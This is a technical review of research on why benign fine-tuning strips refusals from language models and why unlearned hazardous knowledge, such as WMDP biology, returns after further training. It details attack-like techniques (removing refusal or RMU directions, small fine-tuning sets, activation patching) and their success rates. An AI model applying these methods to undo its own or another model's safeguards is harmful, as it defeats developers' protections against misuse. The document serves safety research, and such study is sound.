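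On a simpler reading, the rise in sharpness could be a symptom of lost refusals and not their cause. The gradient of a log-probability is small when the model already gives the answer a probability close to 1, and larger when it doesn't. If p is the probability of a token, the slope of log p with respect to that token's own score is 1 − p. This is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.5 when p is 0.5, so its square is 2,500 times larger in the second case. A model that has stopped refusing gives refusals a low probability, and their measured sharpness may rise for that reason alone. The science questions also fit this reading, since the model got only somewhat worse at them.

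#### Refusal and general ability

The behavioural results are striking however one interprets the sharpness. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Alpaca for five epochs and tested them on the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 experiments.

| Alpaca examples and method | Llama 3.1 8B: attack success | Llama 3.1 8B: MMLU | Qwen2.5 7B: attack success | Qwen2.5 7B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
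| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| 100, full fine-tuning | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| 100, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| 5,000, full fine-tuning | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| 5,000, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

Llama lost substantial general ability after 100 examples, though Guo and colleagues describe the loss as mild. Its MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Because guessing scores 25%, that is nearly a third of its margin above chance. After 5,000 examples, full fine-tuning left it barely better than guessing. These settings damaged the model in general, including its refusals. With LoRA, 100 examples harmed neither its general ability nor its refusals.

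The table does contain better evidence that refusals are unusually fragile. After 5,000 examples with LoRA, Llama lost only about three points on MMLU, while the attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 44.8%. After full fine-tuning on 100 examples, Qwen lost less than five points but complied with most of the harmful requests.

They also tried a training method called ASAM, which steers the model towards flatter regions of the loss, where small weight changes matter less. If sharpness were the main cause of the damage, ASAM should prevent much of it. After 100 examples, it reduced attack success from 75.4% to 63.3% for Llama and from 63.6% to 32.7% for Qwen. It also preserved more of both models' MMLU scores, so it may simply have limited the damage overall.

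#### Copying activations back

To find where the failure happens, Guo and colleagues gave Llama extra refusal training on about 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples. They measured the margin m between the scores of the best refusal token and the best compliance token at the start of the reply. They then copied one layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one and calculated how much of the lost margin returned:

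$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{damaged}}}{m_{\text{safe}} - m_{\text{damaged}}}$$

Copying in the safe model's final-layer activations restored 96.9% of the margin. A result near 100% is expected there because the model then only rescales the activations and converts them into token scores, so the patch nearly copies in the safe model's answer. The result therefore doesn't prove Guo and colleagues' claim that the final layer is the main cause of the failure. Lee and colleagues use the same kind of patch as the ceiling for measuring every other layer.

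The earliest layer at which a patch works is more informative. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with harmful data, copying in clean activations about halfway through Llama 3.1 8B restored much of its refusal, so the later layers could still turn those activations into a refusal. They then froze every layer up to that point and repeated the training with 100 harmful examples. Refusal vanished anyway, and a patch could now restore it only at much later layers. The layers damaged in one training run therefore needn't be the only ones where refusal can break. Training on harmless data might have different effects, but a single successful patch isn't enough to tell.

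A second measurement by Guo and colleagues gives their account better support. They used the logit lens to translate the activations at each layer into token scores. In the damaged model, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for compliance words rose earlier and ended higher. Some of the refusal signal had evidently survived but was outweighed by the signal for compliance.

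#### Ten examples to repair it

The damage was also easy to reverse. In the versions of both models with extra refusal training, ten safety examples were enough to bring attack success back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. General ability mostly held up, although one Llama model lost more than ten points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. None of the three ability tests would show whether a repaired model had started to refuse harmless requests.

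Starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also helped, without any training. It cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% for Llama with about 10,000 extra refusal examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% for the version with 256. Guo and colleagues argue that the model must have kept its knowledge of safety, because a fixed phrase adds none. But Qi and colleagues got the same effect from base models without safety training. The phrase works because apologies usually lead into refusals in ordinary text.

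The ten-example repair is harder to dismiss, but it lacks the control that made Jain and colleagues' story experiment convincing. If ten examples taught a model with no refusal training to refuse equally well, the repair wouldn't show that anything had survived. Refusing is a simple habit, and a model might learn it quickly from scratch.

### Conflicting gradients

The main rival explanation is gradient conflict, in which training on some harmless examples pushes the weights in a direction that also makes harmful answers more likely, directly undoing refusal. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) offers a related hypothesis, that a minority of unusual examples causes a disproportionate share of the damage.

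Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, as ranked by each of two published methods. For the standard model, attack success was 52.7% with one ranking and 66.7% with the other, compared with 76.2% for random examples. For the version with the most refusal training, one of the low-conflict sets led to higher attack success than the random set (70.6% against 63.4%). They conclude that conflict affects how bad the damage is but isn't necessary for it.

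The test may be too weak to rule out gradient conflict. The Alpaca examples that rank lowest for conflict can still conflict with refusal to some degree, which could explain the damage they do. With the first ranking, which compares each example's gradient with the gradient of harmful examples, the lowest-ranked examples did less damage than random ones in all three versions of the model, as expected if gradient conflict contributes to the damage.

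*NeuronGuard* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing the gradient of the user's task with the gradient of a safety objective during training. In a large fraction of steps their inner product was negative, so a step that helped one hurt the other. But the sign alone is little indication of the size of the harm, because two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly at right angles, and their inner product is slightly negative about half the time.

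### Curvature and the fourth-power law

That near-orthogonality makes it puzzling that refusals are so fragile. Suppose refusal depends on 8 directions in a model with 8 billion weights. A random update would have about a billionth of its squared length along those directions, so it should barely affect refusal. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that fine-tuning can start out nearly orthogonal to the sensitive directions and still curve towards them as training continues.

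Let θ* be the weights before fine-tuning, g the gradient of the fine-tuning loss there, and H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. F is the Fisher matrix for refusal, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and P keeps only the part of a movement that lies along its top d directions. What Springer and colleagues call the alignment instability condition has three parts:

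- Refusal is sensitive to only a few directions, so that λ_d is at least some positive λ and the eigenvalues after it add up to no more than a small ε.
- Fine-tuning initially avoids those directions, so that ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them, so that ‖F^{1/2}PHg‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

If training follows the gradient in very small steps, then after time t the weights have moved by

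$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + O(t^3)$$

The first term contributes almost nothing along the sensitive directions, because Pg is tiny. The second does contribute, so movement along them grows as t². The damage to refusal is approximately

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\theta - \theta^*)^{\top} F\,(\theta - \theta^*)$$

which is the square of the movement, and therefore grows as t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16. When the gradients conflict from the start, movement along the sensitive directions grows as t and the damage as t², so doubling the time multiplies it by only four.

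The argument assumes that the original model is at or near an optimum for refusal, that the loss is smooth, and that the weights stay near where they started. Real training takes finite, noisy steps, usually with an optimiser that rescales the gradient, so its path can differ from the idealised one. The most important assumption is that the third condition holds. Springer and colleagues don't measure γ for any model, because doing so takes too much computation. Their claim that damage is inevitable applies only where all three conditions hold.

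The proof also has a gap. The lower bound on the damage includes an error term that grows as t³. For small t this is larger than t⁴, so the bound doesn't guarantee any damage where the law is supposed to apply. The gap would close if movement outside the sensitive directions had no effect on refusal, but that is a stronger assumption than the first condition. A small initial overlap is also a problem, because it grows in proportion to t and dominates at the very beginning. The fourth-power law is best treated as a plausible prediction for a limited stretch of training.

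Their experiments test other parts of the theory. In Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, a few directions did account for most of the measured sensitivity. They then calculated an overlap score by putting the total weight change from fine-tuning into the formula for Δu. With full fine-tuning, the score was generally higher for datasets that did more damage. The exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples chosen to weaken refusals. It raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale, but its overlap score did not stand out. With LoRA, there was no clear relationship between the score and the damage.

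Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to predict damage before observing it, but calculating it requires the weight changes from a finished run. It also can't be used to distinguish their account from gradient conflict, because a high score shows that the weights moved in sensitive directions but not whether they headed there from the first step or curved towards them later. Not every run did damage. Llama's harmfulness was 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or school mathematics, almost the same as before training.

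### Predictions that separate the accounts

Several of these explanations can be true together. A wrapper could consist of a few refusal directions that act mainly on the opening words, and fine-tuning could alter it through either conflicting gradients or curvature. The evidence is strongest for the importance of the opening words, because an intervention there prevented most of the damage from fine-tuning on harmless data. The explanations of how such fine-tuning affects the refusal mechanism have weaker support, but they make different predictions.

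Measuring how a model's predictions change over the course of fine-tuning would distinguish gradient conflict from curvature. An experiment could fine-tune the model at a low learning rate and measure, after every step, how far its predictions on harmful prompts had moved from the original model's. If this distance initially grew with the square of training time, that would favour conflict, while growth with the fourth power would favour curvature. Attack success is too coarse a measure because a sudden collapse in refusals is compatible with both explanations. A model's probability of refusing can fall a long way before its most likely first word changes, after which many replies may change at once.

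The choice of training data could also help distinguish these explanations. If conflict is the main cause, examples whose gradients avoid the refusal directions should remain safe to train on. If curvature matters more, training on the same examples should be safe at first but weaken refusals later. A defence that blocks movement along the sensitive directions could measure those directions just once if they stayed fixed, but Springer and colleagues predict that it would fail unless they were remeasured throughout training.

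Under the routing account, sharpness near the output should rise before refusals fail if it contributes to the failure. If it rises only as refusals become less probable, it is probably a by-product. Calculating sharpness from the model's own replies instead of from fixed refusals would also help distinguish these cases, because a drop in the probability of refusal would no longer be enough to raise the measure.

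The repair experiment needs to compare two models that comply with harmful requests equally often, one that has stopped refusing and one that never learned to. Both would receive the same ten safety examples. If the first learned to refuse much faster, without also refusing more harmless requests, some effect of its earlier training must have survived. If both learned at the same rate, the quick repair would show only that refusal is easy to teach.

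## Does knowledge suppressed after training come back?

Suppressed knowledge usually comes back, often after fine-tuning on data unrelated to the suppressed subject. In one test, a widely used unlearning method lost more than 90% of its effect after the model trained on school arithmetic. Other methods lost much less, and one very small model didn't reveal the suppressed fact until researchers trained it on the fact itself. The results differ partly because the methods change different things inside the model.

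### How the main methods work

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. Training normally makes a text more probable, and gradient ascent makes the texts in the forget set less probable. By itself it soon wrecks a model, so developers add a retain term, which is normal training on data that the model should still handle well. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, write the combined loss as

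$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{forget}}}[\log p_\theta(x)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{retain}}}[-\log p_\theta(x)]$$

Training minimizes this loss, and λ sets the balance between forgetting and retaining. Researchers often call this combination of terms gradient difference, or GradDiff. Its weakness is that the logarithm of a probability, in the first term, has no lower limit. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of the forget text long after the model has stopped producing it, which also damages the model's performance on other subjects.

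Preference-based unlearning adds a brake. It derives from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train refusals, which gives the model a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l for each prompt x:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log r(y_w) - \beta \log r(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad r(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

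Here π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the original, so r(y) shows how many times more probable an answer has become since training began. To teach a refusal, the developer makes the refusal the preferred answer and the correct answer the rejected one. Negative preference optimization (NPO) drops the preferred answer and keeps only the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(-\beta \log r(y)\big)\big]$$

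For each example, the gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

$$w = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

The multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks as the forget text becomes less probable than it was in the original model. When the text is a thousand times less probable, the multiplier is about 0.002 with β at 1 but still 0.67 with β at 0.1, so NPO with a small β behaves much like gradient ascent.

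Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP, works on the activations in one chosen layer instead of the output. If h_θ(t) is the activation at token t and h₀(t) is the activation in the original model, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{forget}}}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \|h_\theta(t) - c\,u\|^2\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{retain}}}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \|h_\theta(t) - h_0(t)\|^2\Big]$$

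where u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout training and c sets how far to push along it. The first term drives the activations on forget text towards a meaningless vector, and the second holds the activations on other text where they were. Only the weights in a few layers change. When an RMU model reads about virology, its later layers receive noise and it tends to produce gibberish, but those later layers keep their original weights and whatever those weights store.

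Circuit breaking is a close relative. Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) to stop harmful replies, and developers can also aim it at a body of knowledge. It has no target vector. It turns the activations on forget text away from their original direction until the two are at right angles:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CB}} = c_s\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{forget}}}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos(h_\theta, h_0))\big] + c_r\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{retain}}}\big[\|h_\theta - h_0\|\big]$$

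ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the first term becomes zero once the cosine reaches zero. Training gradually shifts weight from the first term to the second. O'Brien and colleagues tested how well circuit breaking holds up under fine-tuning on WikiText, alongside their filtered models.

These losses measure the probability of certain texts, or the activations those texts produce, not whether a fact is still in the weights.

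### The first recoveries

Li and colleagues already knew that fine-tuning on the forget set undid RMU, but a model trained on that text may just be relearning the subject. Two later groups fine-tuned on data that lacked the answers.

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied five unlearning methods to Zephyr 7B, a small open-weight chat model, using WMDP's forget texts. They looked up public articles related to 15 of the benchmark's questions, had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background, and fine-tuned the unlearned models on those paragraphs. GPT-4 rated the answers to 70 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. Gradient ascent reduced this to 1.27, and fine-tuning brought it back to 6.2. The model unlearned with NPO recovered least, from 1.29 to 4.97.

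A judge that rates how well a reply addresses the question may give a high mark to a fluent answer with wrong details, and the model may learn some of the answers from background articles. A second experiment avoids both problems. Hu and colleagues trained a Llama 2 7B model to memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, used gradient ascent to make it unlearn the excerpt, and then fine-tuned it on general facts about the main characters. They measured how closely its completions matched the novel, with 1 as a perfect match. The score fell from 0.84 to 0.19 after unlearning and rose to 0.78 after fine-tuning. The model couldn't have learned the novel's exact wording from general facts about the characters, so the wording must have survived in the weights.

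*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that unlearned versions of Zephyr 7B regained most of their lost accuracy on WMDP-Bio after LoRA fine-tuning on ten examples from the WMDP retain set. The original model scored 64.4%. Fine-tuning raised the RMU model from 29.9% to 61.6% and the NPO model from 29.5% to 52.7%, while MMLU scores dropped by less than two points. With 1,000 examples, both models recovered fully.

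Łucki and colleagues call these examples unrelated, but the retain set consists of general biology, the subject closest to the forget set. Ten examples could hardly teach a model enough virology to raise its score by 30 points, so the result is still strong evidence of suppression. It is weaker evidence of what fine-tuning on a customer's legal or financial data would do.

### Arithmetic and six unlearned models

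A test in August 2026 used GSM8K, which is much further from biology, to fine-tune six published versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Other groups had already put each version through a different unlearning method for WMDP-Bio. Four of the methods were RMU, NPO, GradDiff and IDK-AP, which trains a model to reply that it doesn't know while preserving its normal answers to other questions. The other two were RMU and NPO, each combined with ILU, which is meant to make unlearning survive later fine-tuning.

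The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio. The unlearned model scored lower, and the third column shows how much of that gap the arithmetic closed.

| Method | WMDP-Bio | Share of gap closed | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% → 69.5% | 92% | 62.5% → 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0% → 57.8% | 61% | 65.3% → 59.4% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% → 54.1% | 59% | 24.9% → 54.7% |
| NPO | 26.8% → 49.3% | 48% | 54.6% → 52.8% |
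| NPO with ILU | 27.2% → 44.3% | 37% | 54.7% → 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% → 40.4% | 14% | 47.3% → 41.1% |

After fine-tuning on arithmetic problems, which contain no virology, the RMU model's score came within four points of the original, even though its general ability fell slightly. New virology knowledge or better general ability therefore can't easily explain the recovery. ILU helped, since the model that combined it with RMU recovered only about two-thirds as much of its gap as the model with RMU alone.

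The other rows are harder to interpret. GradDiff had reduced the model to guessing on MMLU as well as on WMDP-Bio, and both scores rose by nearly 30 points after fine-tuning on GSM8K. The arithmetic training seems to have restored the model's general ability to answer multiple-choice questions, so the result can't show that anything specific to biology came back. It does suggest that much of the model's knowledge had survived GradDiff, because GSM8K teaches very little of what either test covers.

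A second problem is that a model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by picking the longest answer. IDK-AP and NPO with ILU ended below that score, and NPO alone ended just above it. The two NPO models also wrote incoherent text in reply to any prompt. Their gains may reflect a change in which option gets the highest probability rather than knowledge the models could use.

IDK-AP looks like the most durable method, but it also did a lot of damage to the model's general abilities. The model's MMLU score was 18 points below that of RMU with ILU before fine-tuning on arithmetic, and it fell another six points afterwards. The model might fail to recover its biology knowledge because it has become worse in general.

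#### Refusal was not the obstacle

If an unlearned model is only refusing to answer, then removing the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified should bring the knowledge back. Only one of the six models, RMU with ILU, allowed a clean test. Removing the direction cut its refusals of AdvBench's harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but its WMDP-Bio score did not rise. The 95% confidence interval excluded any gain above 1.4 points.

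In the plain RMU model, removing the direction only partly reduced refusals. The replies from GradDiff and the NPO models were too garbled to judge. IDK-AP had no refusals to remove, although the original Llama refused 98% of the harmful requests. A procedure meant to suppress one body of knowledge had therefore also undone the model's ordinary safety training.

Arditi and Chughtai showed in 2024 that part of RMU's effect depends on a different direction, the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on forget text. Removing this direction raised the RMU model's score from 28.0% to 53.9% and the RMU with ILU model's score from 34.3% to 57.9%. MMLU stayed flat, and removing random directions had no significant effect. The RMU with ILU model therefore still contained much of the biology knowledge, and the mechanism that suppressed it was separate from refusal.

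#### What the recovered answers look like

WMDP-Bio scores come from comparing the probabilities of four options, so a model can score well without being able to explain its answers. The August test also examined written answers to questions where removing this second direction had changed the model's choice. The reasoning supported the correct answer in 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for RMU with ILU. In the other cases, it contradicted the chosen answer, failed to support it or made no sense.

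Some of this incoherence was there before the recovery. On questions that the two models had answered correctly all along, their reasoning was sound only 63% and 60% of the time. The samples were small (the percentages are all consistent with groups of 30 answers), and an even smaller check after the arithmetic fine-tuning found a similar pattern. Hu and colleagues found the same limit with RMU. Fine-tuning easily restored the model's multiple-choice answers, but they could not get it to complete sentences on the subject again. A rise on WMDP-Bio is good evidence that knowledge survived, but it overstates how much practical help the model can give.

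### What kind of text brings knowledge back?

Suppressed knowledge can come back when a model is fine-tuned on related text. Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorise lists of common first names, in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, and then made it unlearn them. Next they fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The model went back to writing "Mark" after "Anthony" in every test when the pair had occurred seven times in the original lists, and in none when it had occurred once. Less closely related text had weaker effects. Fine-tuning on women's names restored the pair in 20% of tests, and gibberish in 9%.

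Their explanation is that gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of each token given the tokens before it, without breaking the association between one part of a text and another. If fine-tuning makes the first part probable again, the second part becomes probable too.

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that the sentence structure of the fine-tuning text matters more than its subject in restoring forgotten knowledge. They first re-examined a benchmark called BLUR, in which datasets on the forgotten subject had restored the most knowledge. Those datasets were larger, so models trained on them for more steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the best result during training, most of the related datasets' advantage disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about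 as much knowledge as text about the character.

Their main experiment used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They took a Llama 2 7B model that had learned all of it, unlearned ten authors, and tested whether the model could still give those authors' full names. One fine-tuning set asked other questions about the same ten authors. The other asked for full names, but of different authors. To measure how similar two sentences are, they used

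$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

where d is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other. The questions about other authors' names averaged 0.45 against the forgotten ones, and the questions about the same authors averaged 0.23.

In one comparison, the model recovered 80% of the forgotten names after 23 fine-tuning steps on the questions about other authors' names. It recovered none after 23 steps on questions about the forgotten authors, even though those questions contained the names it was supposed to give. Yoon and colleagues repeated both runs with a model that had never trained on the ten authors. That model stayed at 0% throughout, so the answers could not have been learned from either set.

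The reason seems to be that unlearning had mostly suppressed the phrasing of the answers. Nearly all the forgotten answers began with words such as "The full name of the author is", and unlearning lowered the probability of this template more than that of the names. When Yoon and colleagues supplied the opening, the unlearned model completed it with the forgotten name about 90% of the time. This closely resembles a refusal that depends on its first few words. Fine-tuning on other authors' names made the opening probable again, and the model then produced the forgotten names.

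Rewriting the forget questions in many different forms before unlearning largely prevented this recovery. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the varied questions, neither supplying the opening nor any amount of fine-tuning tested brought the names back.

The evidence that similar syntax brings knowledge back is strong in TOFU, where the questions follow rigid patterns, and weaker elsewhere. In a WMDP experiment, Yoon and colleagues took a biochemistry passage about an enzyme called ACE and replaced its key terms with irrelevant words such as "kayaks" and "viaducts". Fine-tuning on the altered passage almost fully restored the original knowledge. But the altered passage still contained the name ACE and much of the surrounding wording, so it shared some of the original's content as well as its structure.

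A purely syntactic account doesn't fit the "Lorem ipsum" result either. The text scored 0.18 for similarity to the Harry Potter questions, which Yoon and colleagues treat as comparable to the 0.19 for related text. But the measure counts matching characters, so two unrelated passages may well score that high by chance. A simpler explanation is that almost any further training can weaken a shallow unlearning method.

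The syntax account also can't easily explain why fine-tuning on arithmetic weakened RMU's suppression. WMDP's biology forget set consists of scientific papers, which look nothing like arithmetic word problems. Yoon and colleagues tested gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, all of which train on the model's outputs. But RMU changes a few layers so that text on certain subjects produces noise, rather than suppressing a template. Fine-tuning on any text might make those layers work normally again.

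### Two methods from 2026

K-FADE, which McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, tries to suppress a subject while changing as little else as possible. It takes a small number of large steps of the form

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_F(\theta)$$

where L_F rises as the forget text becomes less probable, and η sets the size of the step. The matrix G records how strongly each change in the weights would alter the model's outputs on retain data. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the step in directions that would disturb those outputs and enlarges it in directions that wouldn't. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable.

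On Zephyr 7B, eight such steps reduced WMDP-Bio from 64.3% to 30.1% and MMLU only from 58.4% to 57.2%. McKinney and colleagues then fully fine-tuned the model for 200 steps on WikiText, with eight sequences per step. The same fine-tuning returned models treated with RMU or another method, ELM, to the original model's WMDP-Bio score. K-FADE resisted the WikiText training better than either, but its suppression failed when they trained on harmless biology papers from the retain set.

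A company that controls the weights has a cheap remedy. It can save the change that unlearning made to the weights and add it again after a customer's fine-tuning:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{original}})$$

This step restored part of the suppression for all three methods and worked best for K-FADE, even after training on the forget set itself. It does not protect open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can skip the step.

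Exclusive Unlearning takes the opposite approach to K-FADE's precision. The developer names only the subjects to keep, such as medicine, and the method suppresses everything else. Sasaki and colleagues replace the forget set in the gradient-ascent loss with text that the model generates itself. For a text of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the new forgetting term is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[\log p_\theta(x)] = \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_u) - T\log V$$

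where p_u gives every token the same probability. Minimising it therefore pushes the model towards choosing its words at random, and the retain term protects the chosen subject. When the output is close to random, the system returns a fixed refusal.

For a medical version of Llama 3.2 1B, this method reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) from over 50% to almost zero. When Sasaki and colleagues then fine-tuned a treated model on 400 examples from Alpaca, the success rate rose to about 40%. They conclude that the method suppresses harmful abilities without fully erasing them, and recommend it only for models that nobody will fine-tune again.

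That figure counts harmful answers, so it isn't comparable with WMDP-Bio scores. Exclusive Unlearning had suppressed everything outside medicine, including general conversation, which Alpaca trains. Once the model could respond to ordinary instructions again, it could also respond to harmful ones.

### A secret that stayed hidden

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) report a case in which unrelated text did not restore what unlearning had suppressed. They trained a tiny four-layer model with about 810,000 weights to complete a sentence with a secret. They traced this behaviour to one of the model's 32 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) and edited only that head, which reduced the probability of the secret from 1.000 to about 1 in 8,000.

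The researchers then fine-tuned the edited model for 50 steps on background text that never mentioned the secret. The probability the model assigned to the secret stayed below 0.0026, compared with below 0.016 for a model with random weights, which had never known the secret. By this measure, the two models were indistinguishable.

By contrast, when Rupa and Andy trained on the secret itself, its probability rose back above 0.90 within one to three steps for all four edit locations they tried. They take this as a sign that the edits never removed the secret. Comparing against a model that had never learned it would make the evidence stronger, because a network this small might learn a single sentence almost as quickly from scratch. Even the unedited model took two steps on the same measure, so the differences between the four edits mean little.

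The model is too small to predict how Llama would behave, and 50 steps is a short run. But the experiment shows that suppression surviving unrelated fine-tuning is weak evidence that the knowledge was erased.

### How closely does this resemble losing a refusal?

Two of these studies applied the same fine-tuning to refusal-trained and unlearned models. Łucki and colleagues used DPO to train a version of Zephyr to refuse WMDP questions, which lowered its WMDP-Bio score to 27.9%. Fine-tuning on the ten biology examples raised it to 57.0%, closing 80% of the gap to the original model. The same examples closed 66% of the gap for NPO and 92% for RMU, so RMU was less durable than the refusal training it was meant to improve on.

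In the TOFU experiments, Yoon and colleagues compared gradient ascent and NPO with two refusal-style methods (DPO and training on "I don't know" answers). The refusal-style models stopped giving the forgotten names sooner, but recovered nearly all of them within a few steps of fine-tuning. The gradient ascent and NPO models recovered fewer names. This seems to conflict with the August test, in which the "I don't know" method IDK-AP recovered least. The difference may come from the fine-tuning data, since Yoon and colleagues used questions of the same form as the forgotten ones, while the August test used arithmetic. It may also come from the general damage to the IDK-AP model.

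More durable methods often did more damage to the model's other abilities. NPO held up better than RMU in both Zephyr and Llama 3, but it lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by six points, compared with one for RMU, and left the Llama model unable to write coherent text. K-FADE is the main exception so far, but its advantage did not extend to text on neighbouring subjects.

Suppressed knowledge behaves most like a refusal when unlearning changed something the model also uses for other tasks, such as the opening words of an answer or the activations in a few layers. Fine-tuning on other material retrains those parts, and its loss does not penalize undoing the change. Knowledge stays suppressed for longer when fine-tuning does not affect the altered part, as with the background text in the tiny model, or when the developer has suppressed the fact in many wordings. Training on the fact itself, or on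 closely related text, may still restore it.

A model that loses its refusals can usually answer about as well as it could before safety training, but an unlearned model that recovers may pick the right option and then give a muddled explanation, because unlearning has damaged more than its access to the facts. When a model recovers little, as the IDK-AP model did, fine-tuning on arithmetic can't show why. Its score could still be 33 points short because the knowledge is gone, because it is better hidden, or because the model has become worse at answering questions of any kind.

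## How can hidden knowledge be told from missing knowledge?

A low score on a knowledge test can't show whether the knowledge is hidden or missing, because a model gives wrong answers in both cases.

*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) demonstrated the problem using small models with known contents. Kaleem invented 156 people and taught GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base the birth cities of 108 of them. To hide 48 of these facts, Kaleem froze the lower layers and applied NPO to the layers above, so the lower layers still processed every question exactly as before. For comparison, Kaleem trained other copies that never saw those 48 facts.

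The hiding models and the never-taught models answered almost equally badly. Kaleem measured the difference with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen fact scores higher in one model than in the other, where 0.5 means no difference. AUROC stayed between 0.51 and 0.58, even when Kaleem rephrased the questions.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as erasure. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) treats knowledge as erased if no prompt can bring it back, even when light fine-tuning can. RMU erases knowledge by that standard, but for anyone able to fine-tune the model, the knowledge is only hidden.

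### A definition of complete removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a stricter standard for removal. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, but a developer could have trained and unlearned a model in the same way in a world where it was 1949. If unlearning removes the fact completely, nobody could tell from the finished weights which world the model came from. The weights might still differ by chance, as they do between any two training runs, but not in a way that depends on the year.

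Mutual information measures how much one unknown quantity reveals about another. If Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method, removal is complete when

$$I(U(\theta);Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid U(\theta)) = 0$$

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone looks at the weights, and H(Y | U(θ)) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If both years are equally likely at first, H(Y) is one bit. If looking at the weights always reveals the year, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is one bit. If it always leaves one of the two years 90% likely, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. It is zero only if both years are still equally likely.

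A model can therefore fail this standard by being wrong too reliably. If it always picked the wrong one of the two years, it would score 0% on the question, but anyone who knew this could work out the right year. Kaleem found a similar trace in every unlearned model. All of them gave the correct city a much lower probability than the never-taught models did. Part of the drop was general damage, which also affected people the models had never learned about. But the drop was 7 to 44 nats larger for the forgotten people (one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability). The smallest gap, for RMU, is a factor of about 800.

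Nobody can calculate this mutual information for a real language model, since that would take many training runs with each possible answer. The definition also works only for facts that a model couldn't guess from its other knowledge. Deeb and Roger therefore designed a test that estimates whether the information is still in the model.

### Training on some facts to recover others

The test needs a set of independent facts, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others. The developer applies unlearning to all of them and then splits them at random into two groups, T and V. An attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on T and tests it on V. Because T gives no help with V, any clear improvement on V must come from information still in the weights. The attack can work because the same procedure suppressed both groups, so reversing it for T may also reverse it for V.

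This avoids the ambiguity of training on the forgotten facts themselves, where a model may simply be learning them afresh.

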